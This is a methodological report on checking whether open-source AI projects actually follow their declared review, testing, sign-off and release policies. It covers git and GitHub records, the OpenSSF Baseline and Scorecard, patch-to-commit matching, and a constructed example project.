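# Verifying declared safety processes in open-source AI projects from development records

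## What open AI projects promise and what their records contain

Open-source AI projects publish their code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and many also publish rules about how they work. MaxText, a Google library for training large language models, is typical. Its *How to Contribute* contains the rule "All submissions, including submissions by project members, require review." Developers review submissions on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project with their discussion, reviews and test results attached. How could someone outside Google tell whether MaxText's developers follow this rule?

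Outsiders have more evidence for checking the promises of open-source AI projects than for checking most corporate promises. Work on GitHub leaves a development record, which is the stored history of a project's changes, discussions, reviews, test runs and releases. Verifying a declaration (a project's public statement that it follows some safety process) means comparing it with this record. For example, if a project reviewed its code as declared, each pull request should show traces of review, such as comments or a second person's approval. Code review is a general quality measure, but it also counts as a safety process because it gives a second person the chance to stop a harmful change.

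Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outsiders often lack the means to assess whether an AI developer acts on its stated principles, and that many claims about AI development are too vague to assess with public information. They call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if evidence can bear on how likely it is to be true. MaxText's rule is fairly verifiable by this definition, since a single change accepted without a review would count against it. An outsider would have no comparable evidence to look for when assessing one of their sample claims, that a developer will act in a way that aligns with society's interests.

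A development record can show that a process ran, but not that the people who ran it were competent or that the resulting system is safe. For example, an approval may look the same in the record whether the reviewer spent ten seconds or a day studying the change.

The question still matters to the many developers who build software on models that others trained, because they depend a good deal on what the models' makers tell them. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers and surveyed 86 practitioners. Most understood reasonably well how AI components fail, but their precautions were often inadequate when they chose a model, and poor documentation made the work harder.

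### The kinds of declaration

Contribution rules such as MaxText's cover every change to a project, and their wording is often a template. *How to contribute*, from the machine-learning compiler project OpenXLA, contains a sentence about submissions identical to the one in MaxText's rules. Both projects may still follow the rule, but its wording is little evidence of how seriously either team takes it.

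Security policies explain how to report a vulnerability privately and sometimes how soon the maintainers will answer. Release policies set conditions for publishing a new version, such as passing certain tests or getting a named person's approval. Like contribution rules, both describe what people should do but don't show whether they did it.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its use, evaluation and limits. Much of it is a report about the past. If a developer writes in the card that it tested the model for dangerous outputs before release, that statement is already true or false when the card is published.

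Company pledges usually appear in press statements and blog posts, often after something has gone wrong. In May 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, attributed a series of political outputs to an unauthorised change in the chatbot's standing instructions. The Decoder reported that xAI then promised to publish those instructions on GitHub and tighten its review process so that individual employees could not make unauthorised changes. Anyone can check the first promise by looking for the published files, but records of the review process stay inside the company unless xAI releases them.

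### What git stores

Most software projects use git, a program that records successive states of a set of files. The files and their recorded history together form a repository. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* counts some 1.6 million AI-related repositories on the site in 2024, from programming frameworks such as PyTorch to models such as Grok.

The history consists of commits, each of which records one state of the project. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Basic Git Concepts* lists a commit's contents as an author, a committer, a date, a message and a pointer to a complete snapshot of the files. A commit also holds the identifiers of its parents, the commits that came directly before it. The first commit in a repository has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge commit, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more.

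A git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created the commit object, as Mintlify explains in its guide to git. They can be different people, as when one person submits a patch and another adds it to the project. A separate committer is therefore a sign that someone else, or the hosting site's software, handled the change, but it is weak evidence that anyone examined the change. Git takes both names from the settings of whoever creates the commit, so neither name proves identity.

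Git gives every stored object an identifier, or hash: a checksum of 40 hexadecimal characters that it computes from the object's content plus a short header. In an example from Git's online book, the text "test content" produces an identifier that begins with d670460b, and the same text will produce the same identifier on any computer. Because a commit's content includes its parent's identifier, the identifiers form a chain. Write s(n) for the snapshot of the nth commit, m(n) for its names, dates and message, and H for the hash function. For a history without merges, the identifier of the nth commit is then

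h(n) = H(s(n), h(n−1), m(n)).

Each Git commit includes its parent's identifier, so changing one word in an old commit changes its identifier and those of all the commits that follow it. This is why Git's glossary describes an object as something that nobody can change; an edit creates a new object with a new identifier. An outsider who wrote down the latest identifier a year ago can check whether the history up to that point is still the same. However, the chain doesn't show that the names and dates were true when someone entered them, and a project's owner can still publish a rewritten chain in place of the old one.

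A branch is a line of development. Git stores it as a label on the line's latest commit and moves the label forward as work continues. Developers typically work on a side branch and then merge it into the main one. Merging usually creates a merge commit, but in a "fast-forward" merge git only moves the label. A project can therefore put every change through a pull request and still have no merge commits on its main branch. A tag is a readable name for one commit, and projects commonly use tags to mark the exact state of the code that became a numbered version.

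### What only the hosting site stores

Git does not record issues, pull requests or approvals. GitHub and similar sites add these and keep them in their own databases. GitHub's *Backing up a repository* explains how to use git to make a full copy, or clone, which contains the project's files and their revision history. Rewind's *GitHub backup* lists what the clone lacks, including issues, review discussions and approvals. Rewind sells backup services, so it has an interest in overstating what is missing, but its list is consistent with GitHub's account.

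| Item | What it holds | In a git clone? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A snapshot of the files, author, committer, date, message, parents | Yes |
| Branch | A moving label on the latest commit in a line of work | Yes |
| Tag | A name for one commit, often a version number | Yes |
| Issue | A discussion of a bug, a risk or a proposal | No |
| Pull request | A proposed change with its discussion | Only the commits that developers merge |
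| Approval | A reviewer's recorded acceptance of a change | No |
| Continuous integration (CI) run | The results of automatic building and testing of a change | No, though the file that defines the tests often is |
| Release | A published version with notes and files to download | Only the tag behind it |
| Branch protection rule | A condition for merging, such as a required approval | No |

Someone who clones MaxText therefore gets the full history of the code but almost none of the evidence about its reviews. GitHub offers a fuller export, called a migration archive, but warns that this also omits some data, including discussions and Git Large File Storage objects. Large File Storage is an extension, commonly used for model weights, that keeps big files outside the ordinary history. Even after a git clone, those files have to be fetched with a separate command.

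GitHub displays the result of a CI run as a status check, a mark next to the commit. According to GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check, and a skipped job reports "Success". A green mark alone is therefore poor evidence that a test ran, and the log of the run is much better evidence. A release date also does not establish when the developers finalized the code. According to GitHub's *About releases*, every release is based on a tag, but people can create the two at different times.

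### Review, approval, testing and sign-off

A project that describes its changes as "checked" could mean that they were reviewed, approved, tested or signed off. In a review, someone other than the author examines a change before the project accepts it. Approval is a reviewer's recorded acceptance of the change. Testing means running the software and comparing what it does with what it should do, and in CI a machine does this without anyone reading the change. Sign-off is a recorded statement in which a named person takes responsibility, though what they take responsibility for differs between projects.

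A reviewer on GitHub can comment, approve or request changes. Reviewers can review a change without approving it by only commenting, and they can also click "approve" without reading it. Anyone with read access can submit a review, which on a public project means almost anyone with an account, so the value of an approval depends on who gave it. Administrators can require approvals before a change is merged, but they do not have to.

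Linux kernel developers separate these acts by adding standard lines to the commit message. Gerrit, a code-review system, reproduces their definitions in its documentation. "Tested-by" means that the named person tested the change successfully in some environment. In a "Reviewed-by" line, the named person states that they did a technical review of whether the change was ready for inclusion and reported any concerns to the submitter. An older version of the page also describes "Acked-by", a less formal record of approval, often from a maintainer who neither wrote nor forwarded the change. "Signed-off-by" means only that the signer helped to develop the change or passed it along.

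Unlike approvals on GitHub, these lines are part of the commit message, so the commit hash covers them and every clone contains them. However, whoever writes the message can type in any name.

"Signed-off-by" is the easiest of these lines to misread as a safety check. In the kernel, and in other projects that have adopted the same practice, it refers to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a text of four short clauses. The contributor certifies one of the following:

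- they created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of their knowledge, permits them to submit it;
- someone else who certified the same gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

The contributor accepts in the remaining clause that the contribution and a record of it, including the sign-off, are public and may be kept indefinitely. No clause concerns correctness, testing or safety. A contributor could truthfully sign off a change that disables a model's content filter if they had the right to submit it. The signer is also very often the author, and in those cases the sign-off is not evidence that a second person was involved.

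For the legal side, MaxText instead requires a Contributor License Agreement, under which contributors keep their copyright and permit the project to use and redistribute their work. An outsider who found no "Signed-off-by" lines in MaxText's commits would learn nothing from that about its reviews.

A project can attach further duties to the "Signed-off-by" line. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add the line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) dates the document to version 7.0 of the kernel and notes that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised it, did not commit to enforcing it. The sign-off on an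 AI-assisted kernel change therefore implies that a person should have reviewed the code, but the same line in another project may not imply this, because the duty comes from the kernel's policy.

### Public development, published code and weights alone

The records an outsider should expect to find depend on where the work took place. When a project develops in public, the hosting site records its issues, pull requests, reviews and CI results as the work happens. If such a project requires review of every submission, but the record shows no second person involved in a large share of its accepted changes, the gap needs an explanation.

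Other teams develop in private and publish the code when it is ready. The public repository may then begin with one very large commit, followed by occasional updates of similar size. The public record would look the same whether the team had reviewed every line internally or none at all. Missing pull requests are therefore expected and are not a sign of a broken promise. Some companies may also handle outsiders' changes on GitHub and employees' changes in an internal tool. A rule like MaxText's, which explicitly includes project members, is then harder to check because the employees' reviews would not be public.

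An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training code, data and tests. Many such models are on Hugging Face, which Gao and colleagues describe as the largest registry of pre-trained models, with over a million models and datasets. When a developer releases the weights alone, the repository typically holds the parameter files, some configuration and a model card. Its commits record uploads and edits to the card, but not how the developer trained the model or who examined the test results. Reviewing individual code changes doesn't apply to such a release, because the weights are the output of a training run. An outsider can usually establish when the files appeared and how the card has changed since. They would also need the test code and results as evidence that the safety tests on the card took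 place, and the developer may have published these elsewhere or not at all.

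## Turning a safety promise into claims that can be checked

Few declarations are precise enough to compare directly with a development record. A checker first has to split them into claims. For most safety promises, each claim needs to state who acts, what they do, which changes or releases it applies to, what triggers the action and when it is due.

MaxText requires review for all submissions. In this rule, the act is a review, the object is a submission, and the trigger is someone sending one in. The rule has no actor or deadline. Most developers would take it to mean that someone other than the author must review a change before it is merged. Read literally, it would also allow an author to review their own change a week after merging it.

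When a promise's wording allows more than one reading, the checker should write down a strong reading and a weak one, so that any record that satisfies the strong reading also satisfies the weak one. The checker can then conclude that the project broke its promise only if the record fails even the weak reading, and that it kept the promise only if the record satisfies the strong one. If the record satisfies only the weak reading, the promise is too vague to settle the case.

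Some published rules are already close to this form. The *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lists 64 security requirements, called controls, in three levels for projects of increasing size. Many controls specify when the requirement applies. For example, under one Level 3 control, when someone makes a commit to the primary branch, the version control system must require approval from at least one human other than the author before merging.

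That control requires a setting to be switched on, so a project whose members had always reviewed each other's work but had never switched it on would fail. A Level 2 control requires automated checks on a commit to "pass or be manually bypassed", so a commit that failed its tests still complies if someone deliberately overrode the failure.

### Writing down the expected trace

Before opening the record, the checker writes down the trace that each claimed process would leave and the finding that would count against the claim. If a project promises review before merging, the trace is a comment or approval from another account that predates the merge, and a merged change without one would count against the claim. The checker should set aside as unverifiable any statement that no finding could count against, such as "we take safety seriously when we release models".

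The trigger determines which cases to examine. For a promise that someone reviews every change, the checker should start from the changes that reached the main branch and then look for the pull request behind each one. Starting from the project's pull requests would miss the worst cases, in which a developer pushes a commit directly to the main branch and skips both the pull request and the review.

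### SWE-CC: twelve rulebooks turned into programs

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of procedure to the contribution rules of twelve open-source Python projects, including Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. AI coding agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work on the resulting benchmark, SWE-CC. The researchers' method of turning written rules into tests is more useful than this result for checking a project's promises.

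The researchers had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 5, read each project's contributor documentation at a fixed version. The agent split sentences into single obligations, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and recorded the original wording and its location. One researcher then compared every extracted rule with its source. The researchers read pull-request templates as raw files because the formatted page hides comments that often contain instructions, and without them a rule can be misread as its opposite.

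This produced 1,759 rules. A rule stayed in scope only if it passed two tests. For the observability test, the researchers had to name the file, comparison or output that a check would examine. For the decidability test, they had to write down what failure would look like without needing a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". They also removed duplicates and rules whose trigger depended on unavailable facts, which left 989 rules. Of these, 166 were only recommendations, leaving 823 mandatory policies.

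| What a check has to open | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finished files or the commit message | 684 | SymPy's 71-character limit on the first line of a commit message |
| Two states of the code, to compare them | 66 | A new test must fail before the fix and pass after it |
| A record of what the contributor did | 73 | Django contributors must disclose the AI tools they used |
| Nothing, because a person has to judge | None kept | Editorial standards with no written pass mark |

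An agent then wrote a short program, or checker, for each policy. The first part selects the items the policy covers, and the second part marks each one as satisfied, violated or undetermined. If the first part selects nothing, the result is "inapplicable", not a pass. The agent's guide gives the example of a ban on force-pushing, which means overwriting published commits. The checker should select every push and then check for the force option. A checker that selected only forced pushes could find violations but could never record that someone had complied.

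The researchers tested the programs on 2,603 invented cases with known answers. Two software engineers independently examined 150 of the programs and accepted an estimated 87.2%, after weighting for the size of each project's rulebook. About one program in eight was therefore wrong even after passing its tests, most often because it selected items that the rule didn't cover. Anyone who automates this work should expect similar errors and have a person compare each program with the sentence it was based on.

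Only 294 of the 823 checkers test exactly whether their policy was followed. The other 529 rely on a visible stand-in. For example, Django asks for commit subjects in the past tense, and the checker tests whether the subject starts with a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Most stand-ins for safety processes are weaker, such as using an approval as evidence that someone read the code carefully.

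SWE-CC is good evidence that people can turn written project rules into tests, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with safety promises. About 83% of its policies concern the finished product. A promise of review or pre-release testing concerns how the work was done, so two identical patches can differ in whether they comply with it. Before extracting any policies, the researchers also excluded rules about merging, releasing and reviewing other people's work, because their purpose was to grade contributors.

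Only 12 of the 823 policies also had a close counterpart in another project, and some conflicted directly. Django, for example, requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. A checker therefore has to start from the project's own text. A general list of good practices can suggest what to look for, but a project that departs from it hasn't necessarily broken a promise.

### Fixing the period and the policy version

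Projects revise their rules, so each change or release should be judged by the rule that applied at the time. If a project adopts a review requirement in July and deletes it in October, the changes it merged without review in August still violate the requirement, but those from March don't.

Policy files usually sit in the repository with the code, so git keeps their history. The checker lists the commits that edited the file, including under any earlier name, and reads the version on the main branch when the period began. If a later edit changes an obligation, the checker splits the period at that edit. Because dates in git come from the contributor's computer, the merge time on the hosting site is a better guide to when new wording took effect. If the policy is on a website instead, the checker needs an archived copy from the period.

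When a project promises to follow an outside standard, both the project and the standard can change. On the overview page of its *Open Source Project Security Baseline*, OpenSSF asks users to state their compliance against a specific version, and it has versions dated October 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. OpenBao, a program for storing passwords and keys, has a page of the same name where its developers track their own compliance. They list 20 controls at Level 1, but the August 2026 version has 24. The claim "We meet Level 1" could therefore be true under one version and false under another.

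Some standards have a transition period. OpenSSF's *PR Metrics*, a compliance page for a tool that labels pull requests by size, marks the controls added in the February 2026 version of the standard as "future" and lists 1 June 2026 as the date they take effect. A project that had not met one of these controls in April had not broken a commitment.

### Deciding first what the record could show

OpenSSF also develops Scorecard, a program that automatically examines a repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of several checks, such as whether releases are signed. OpenSSF presents Scorecard partly as a way to measure whether projects meet existing policies, including the Baseline. The Baseline lists the related Scorecard check beside some groups of controls. For example, it links the controls that protect the primary branch to the Branch-Protection check. OpenSSF warns that such links to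 outside frameworks may not be complete matches.

A mapping between rules and checks is more useful if it also marks the rules that no check can settle. Four labels are enough: covered, partial, gap and not observable. The table applies them to Baseline controls as an outsider would, using only the public record and Scorecard.

| Label | Meaning | Baseline control as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | An existing check can settle the claim | The repository contains no generated executable files |
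| Partial | The record can settle only part of the claim | The system requires approval by a human other than the author |
| Gap | The evidence is public, but no existing check examines it | Each release comes with a log of its changes |
| Not observable | The public record would not contain the evidence | Members use multi-factor authentication for sensitive actions |

More work on the public record, such as reading the release notes by hand or writing a new check, could fill a gap but won't help with a claim that is not observable. Dang and colleagues kept the same distinction in their counts, separating rules they had chosen not to score from rules for which their set-up produced no evidence.

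The label depends on the record as well as the claim. SWE-CC's set-up had no review thread, no CI service and no second human, so rules about them were not observable. A project developed in public on GitHub may have records of all three. The label can also depend on the checker's access. Scorecard needs administrator access to read some branch-protection settings, so the same control may be labelled covered for the project's owner and only partial for everyone else.

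The checker should label each claim by whether the promised step should leave a public trace, and do so before searching, because the label affects what an empty search means. Suppose a project promises that its safety lead signs off on every release, and a search of the public record finds no sign-offs. If the policy says they are posted in a public release issue, their absence is evidence that they didn't happen. If the lead gives them in a private meeting, the search would find nothing whether or not they happened. A checker who chooses the label after the search can pick the one that fits their existing opinion of the project.

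Dang and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. When their agent decided whether a rule was in scope before recording what evidence the rule needed, it let in rules that only a person's judgement could settle, so they reversed the two steps. They also assessed observability before decidability, because a clear definition of failure doesn't help if there is no evidence to inspect.

### Automatic checks and self-certified badges

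Scorecard bases its scores on the repository itself, so a project can't raise its score just by describing itself well. OpenSSF scans a million widely used projects with it every week and publishes the results, so outsiders can see how a score has changed. The weekly scan omits three checks, including the one for CI tests, because they take too many requests at that scale, so a missing result for one of these checks doesn't mean the project failed it.

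OpenSSF describes Scorecard's checks as heuristics that produce false positives and false negatives, and cautions that the combined score doesn't show what a project does. In an example run in Scorecard's documentation, a repository scored 7.9 out of 10 overall despite getting zero on the security policy check. It got full marks for code review because of a branch setting, although the program found no pull requests. The individual checks and the reasons given for their results are much more useful than the total for testing a particular promise.

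To earn the OpenSSF Best Practices badge, projects answer a questionnaire about themselves, and they may display the badge if their answers meet the criteria. Wheeler (2026) announced in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* that projects can now earn badges for the three Baseline levels in the same way.

OpenSSF's *SafeAI*, the badge page of a tool that scans AI agents for risks, describes a process in which projects "voluntarily self-certify". The SafeAI developers write there that contributors submit pull requests for review before merging, and link to the list of pull requests. Readers can check the list, but the link alone doesn't show that anyone reviewed the pull requests.

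One criterion on that page requires that, in the last six months, the project responded to every vulnerability report within 14 days. This is precise because it specifies an object, a trigger, a deadline and a period. The claim would be easy to check with records of the reports and responses, but SafeAI takes these reports through a private channel, so an outsider can't see when they arrived or when anyone answered.

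Self-certification can cover private matters that no outside scan can reach. Its answers are still declarations, and their value as evidence depends on what they cite. OpenBao's developers state that their GitHub organisation enforces multi-factor authentication for all members, but readers have to take this on trust. On another OpenSSF badge page, an AI assistant's developers support their answer about limited permissions by listing the CI files and the permissions each one sets. Anyone with access to those files can check the answer against them.

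### A constructed example

The following project is invented, and later sections return to it. It develops an AI model and the software around it in public on GitHub. Its policy, which did not change during the year in question, contains three promises:

- (a) a second person reviews every change to safety-relevant code before merging;
- (b) every release passes a safety evaluation first;
- (c) a safety lead signs off each release.

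That year the project merged 600 changes, 60 of which touched safety-relevant files, and published 4 releases. The policy lists the folders that count as safety-relevant. Without such a list, the checker would have to decide which folders count, and the project could dispute every result that depended on that decision.

Promise (b) contains two claims, because a team can run an evaluation and still release a model that failed it. These claims are (b1) and (b2) in the table.

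| | (a) Review | (b1) Evaluation ran | (b2) Release passed | (c) Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone other than the author | Not stated | Not stated | The safety lead at the time |
| Act | Reviews the change | Runs the safety evaluation | Confirms that the result meets the pass mark | Takes responsibility for the release |
| Object | A change to a listed folder | The version to be released | The version to be released | The release |
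| Trigger | Someone proposes the change | The team prepares a release | The team prepares a release | The team prepares a release |
| Deadline | Before the merge | Before publication | Before publication | Not stated |
| Cases | 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected trace | Comments or approval from a second account before the merge | A log that identifies the version and the time of the run | A result and a pass mark set beforehand | A statement from the lead that names the release |
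| Would count against it | A merge with no earlier activity by a second person | A first run after publication, or a run on another version only | A result below the pass mark | A release that the lead refused to sign off, or that someone else signed off in the lead's place |
| Label | Partial | Covered if the evaluation runs in public CI; not observable if it runs privately | As for (b1), if the pass mark is public | Covered if sign-offs are public; not observable if they are private |

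Claim (a) is only partial because the record can show that a second account approved a change but not how carefully the account's owner read it. The labels for the other claims depend on where the team keeps its results and sign-offs, which the policy leaves out. The checker should ask the team where it keeps them before searching and write down the answer.

The deadline for (c) is blank, so on the weak reading, a sign-off the day after publication would keep the promise. On the strong reading, the sign-off has to come before publication, since a later one can't stop an unsafe release.

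Of the year's 600 changes, only the 60 that touched safety-relevant files count as cases for (a). If reviewers had examined 570 of the 600, the overall review rate would be 95%, but the 30 unreviewed changes could all be among those 60, in which case the project would have broken its promise half the time.

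## Collecting the records and linking them

The checker in the constructed example has to find out whether a second person reviewed each of 60 changes before it was merged. Git stores the changes and GitHub stores the reviews. Both records can be incomplete or disappear, so the checker has to save them before matching each review to its change.

### What each source leaves out

An ordinary git clone omits the discussions and any commits that exist only in pull requests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared the tests in 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. They cloned each project, then separately fetched any missing pull-request commits, including those from forks (contributors' own copies of a project).

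Reviews, comments and issues come through the hosting site's API, an interface that programs use to request data. GitHub's search API returns at most 1,000 results per query, so a script that requests all of a large project's pull requests at once will get an incomplete list. Milanese and colleagues split long time periods into shorter ones until every query fell under the limit. The API returns discussions in their current state, so deleted comments are missing.

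GitHub also offers a feed of recent events, such as pushes and comments. A push event includes the branch's latest commit before and after the push, which helps an observer notice overwritten history. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events* limits the feed to 300 events from the past 30 days. GitHub cut the window from 90 days in January 2025, as announced in *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024). An observer can therefore use the feed to check last year's releases only if someone saved it at the time. GitHub (2025) later announced that events would no longer include a field describing a commenter's relationship to the project, though the main API still provides it.

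CI services often delete old logs after a few months, so the green mark for a passed check can remain after its log is gone. Experiment trackers, which log the settings and results of training and evaluation runs, may hold the best evidence that a safety evaluation took place. But teams often keep them private, and the owner can usually delete a run. Mailing-list archives can go back decades, but an emailed patch normally doesn't identify the resulting commit.

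Hugging Face's version history keeps changes to a model's files and model card, along with the commit messages. It lacks other data, including past download counts and a detailed record of how the model's performance changed, according to *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024). Anyone who needs these has to collect them at regular intervals.

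Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, copies git histories but not the discussions on the hosting site. Its copies may contain commits that a project has since removed, so comparing them with the current repository can reveal rewritten history.

The checker should save a copy of all the records before asking the project any questions. A maintainer who is asked "who reviewed this change?" may add a late approval, correct a label or delete an awkward thread, even in good faith. Without an earlier copy, the checker can't tell what the record looked like before. The copy should include a full clone of the repository, the raw API responses, the CI logs, the release files and the policy itself, with the time of each download. If the checker also sends a hash of the whole copy to a third party, they can later show that they haven't altered the copy since.

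### How merging breaks the link

On GitHub, reviewers approve pull requests, but developers build releases from commits. Linking an approval to a release is easy if the approved commits enter the main branch unchanged, but harder if merging replaces them with new ones.

Suppose pull request 412 in the invented project contains two commits. Commit A adds a filter for dangerous outputs, and commit B fixes a mistake that a reviewer found in A. The reviewer approves the pull request. What happens next depends on how the developers merge it.

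| Method | What the branch receives | How to get back to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | A, B and a new commit that joins them to the branch | Look up A or B, which keep their identifiers |
| Squash | One new commit with the combined changes | Use the pull request number in the commit title, if there is one |
| Rebase | New copies of A and B on top of the branch's latest commit | Match the author, the original date and the message |
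| Cherry-pick | A new copy of a single commit, often on a release branch | Look for a note naming the original, or compare the changes themselves |

A rebased commit gets a new identifier even if its code change is identical, because the identifier depends on the commit's parent. Cherry-picking can also separate an approval from what the reviewer approved. Suppose a reviewer catches a mistake in one commit and approves the pull request after a second commit fixes it. If a developer copies only the first commit to the release branch, the release contains the mistake, although the record shows an approval. Ordinary merging can cause a similar problem. Mozilla's developers sometimes merge only part of a set of commits and add the rest later, according to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022).

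Squashing is common. Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, examined 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits and found at least one squashed pull request in 39% of them, up from 18% in 2016. They searched for GitHub's standard title for squashed commits, which ends with the pull request number, so they missed projects that use a different format. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, squashes at least some of its pull requests. Its 19,353 merged pull requests contained 7.3 commits on average, and about 65% had more than one.

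These figures matter more for research on how developers work than for checking whether a project kept its promise to review changes. A squashed commit hides the order of events, but the number in its title usually identifies the pull request, which contains the reviews. Checking is harder when the pull request no longer links to the commits that reviewers discussed. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) describes a pull request in Apache Accumulo, a database project, from which two commits with review comments were no longer accessible.

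Some projects make the link easy to follow. The developers of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, require a signed merge commit with a message in a fixed format and don't allow squashing or rebasing. *Extending the team with a project-specific bot* (2021) describes a bot that checks these conditions, and checks that the person requesting the merge is an authorised maintainer, before it merges anything.

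For other projects, the checker can start with the most reliable link, which is the one resulting commit that GitHub records for each pull request it merges, whichever merge method the developers used. If that record is missing, the checker can try the pull request number in the commit title, then the author, date and message, and finally a comparison of the changes. Some commits will still have no match. For example, if developers merge a pull request on their own computers, GitHub may not mark it as merged. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) lists this problem among the known hazards of GitHub data. The checker should count commits without a match as unlinked, not as unreviewed.

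The checker also needs to know which files each pull request changed. Milanese and colleagues compared the main branch just before and just after the merge. They didn't use the "base" commit that GitHub reports, because it shows the branch as it was when the author opened the pull request. Using it would attribute to the author everything that other people merged in the meantime.

### Matching emailed patches to Linux kernel commits

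Linux kernel developers traditionally send patches to a mailing list, where others reply with comments. The author may send several improved versions before a maintainer adds the patch to the repository. Each email has its own identifier, and so does the resulting commit, but nothing connects these identifiers.

*The List is the Process* (Ramsauer, Lohmann and Mauerer, 2019) gives an example from BusyBox, a set of small Unix tools. In June 2012 Tias Guns emailed a series of six patches. The maintainer, Denys Vlasenko, combined the second and third into one commit and rewrote the message. The commit's date matched neither email's, so a search for the same date or text would not have linked the commit to the emails.

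Their method scores how similar two patches are, ignoring authors and dates because these can change. For the messages, it pairs each word with the closest word in the other message, measured by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other, and averages the results. For the code, it compares added lines with added lines and deleted lines with deleted lines, within matching sections of matching files. With both scores between 0 and 1, the similarity of patches a and b is

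sim(a, b) = w · message(a, b) + (1 − w) · code(a, b).

The best weight for the message, w, was 0.3, which gives the code more influence. The method links two patches if their similarity is at least 0.82. It sets the similarity to zero if one patch changes less than 40% as many lines as the other. If a maintainer rewrites a message heavily but barely changes the code, the message score might be 0.6 and the code score 0.95. The similarity is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845, so the method links the patches.

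The method then combines links into groups. If version 1 resembles version 2, and version 2 resembles the commit, all three go in the same group even if version 1 and the commit look quite different. To save time, the method groups the emails first and then compares only the newest patch in each group with the commits. It also skips pairs that are more than a year apart or have no file in common. These shortcuts let it process the full kernel history in 13 hours on one server, which would otherwise have required about 1.3 trillion comparisons.

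To measure accuracy, the researchers matched one month of emails by hand. May 2012 brought 16,431 emails, of which 5,470 contained patches, and they compared these with 34,732 commits. They then counted pairs of patches. Precision is the share of the pairs grouped by the method that really belong together. Recall is the share of the pairs that really belong together that the method found. With TP for correct pairs, FP for wrongly joined pairs and FN for missed pairs,

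precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Their overall score was the Fowlkes–Mallows index, the square root of precision times recall. Their method scored 0.911, compared with 0.743 for the best earlier method and 0.05 for a random grouping.

The 0.911 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 803,682 combinations of settings using the same month of data and used their own tool to help with the manual matching. They also tested the settings on a second list, where a bot emails every patch that enters one kernel repository. The method found 1,086 correct pairs, joined 18 wrongly and missed 9, so precision was 98.4% and recall was 99.2%. This test was easier, though, because the bot's emails are nearly exact copies of the commits. The settings suit the kernel's small patches and detailed messages, and the researchers advise repeating the evaluation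 for other projects.

Ramsauer and colleagues wanted these links for safety certification. Standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment require a development process that lets an auditor trace how people wrote, reviewed and maintained the code. A carmaker can impose such a process on its own staff but not on an independent open-source community. If it wants to use Linux in a safety-critical system, it has to work out afterwards how closely the community's process met the requirements, and most of the evidence is on the mailing lists. The 2019 paper provides the links and leaves assessing the process to later work. A commit that matches no email may have had no public discussion, or the method may have missed the matching email.

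### Selecting the safety-relevant changes

The policy in the constructed example lists the folders that count as safety-relevant, so the checker can select changes by file path. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, as long as the checker tracks renamed folders. Without such a list, selecting by path can miss important changes, such as an edit to a general settings file that turns off a safety filter.

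Labels on issues and pull requests reflect the developers' judgement, but people apply them unevenly and can change them later. Keyword searches are worse in some ways. A search for "safety" will find changes about "thread safety", which concerns programs doing several things at once, and will miss a change to a content filter that its author described as "cleanup".

Combining signals usually works better than relying on one. Milanese and colleagues counted a file as a test if it was in a standard test folder or met at least two of three rules, one about its path and two about its content. A checker could similarly treat a change as safety-relevant if it modifies a file in a known safety folder or meets two weaker conditions, such as having a relevant label and including a call to the content filter.

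In the most careful method, manual coding, two people independently label each change using a written guide and then compare their answers. At five minutes per change, the 600 changes in the example would take each person 50 hours. A practical compromise is to select candidates automatically and read only those.

Precision and recall also apply to selecting safety-relevant changes. Suppose the checker uses keywords instead of the folder list and selects 80 of the 600 changes. If 48 of those are among the 60 safety-relevant ones, precision is 48/80, or 60%, and recall is 48/60, or 80%.

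The 32 wrongly selected changes waste time, and if one was unreviewed, the checker could accuse the project of breaking a promise that didn't cover that change. The checker can avoid this mistake by reading each apparent violation. The 12 missed changes are more dangerous because the checker never looks at them. If the project reviewed all 48 relevant changes that the search found but none of the 12 that it missed, the checker would report a review rate of 100% when the true rate was 80%. High recall therefore matters most when the checker is about to conclude that a project kept its promise.

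To estimate recall, the checker has to read some of the changes that the search rejected. If a random 100 of the 520 rejected changes included two relevant ones, the checker would estimate that the search had missed about ten. An estimate based on two cases is rough, but it is better than assuming the search missed nothing.

### AI agents as annotators

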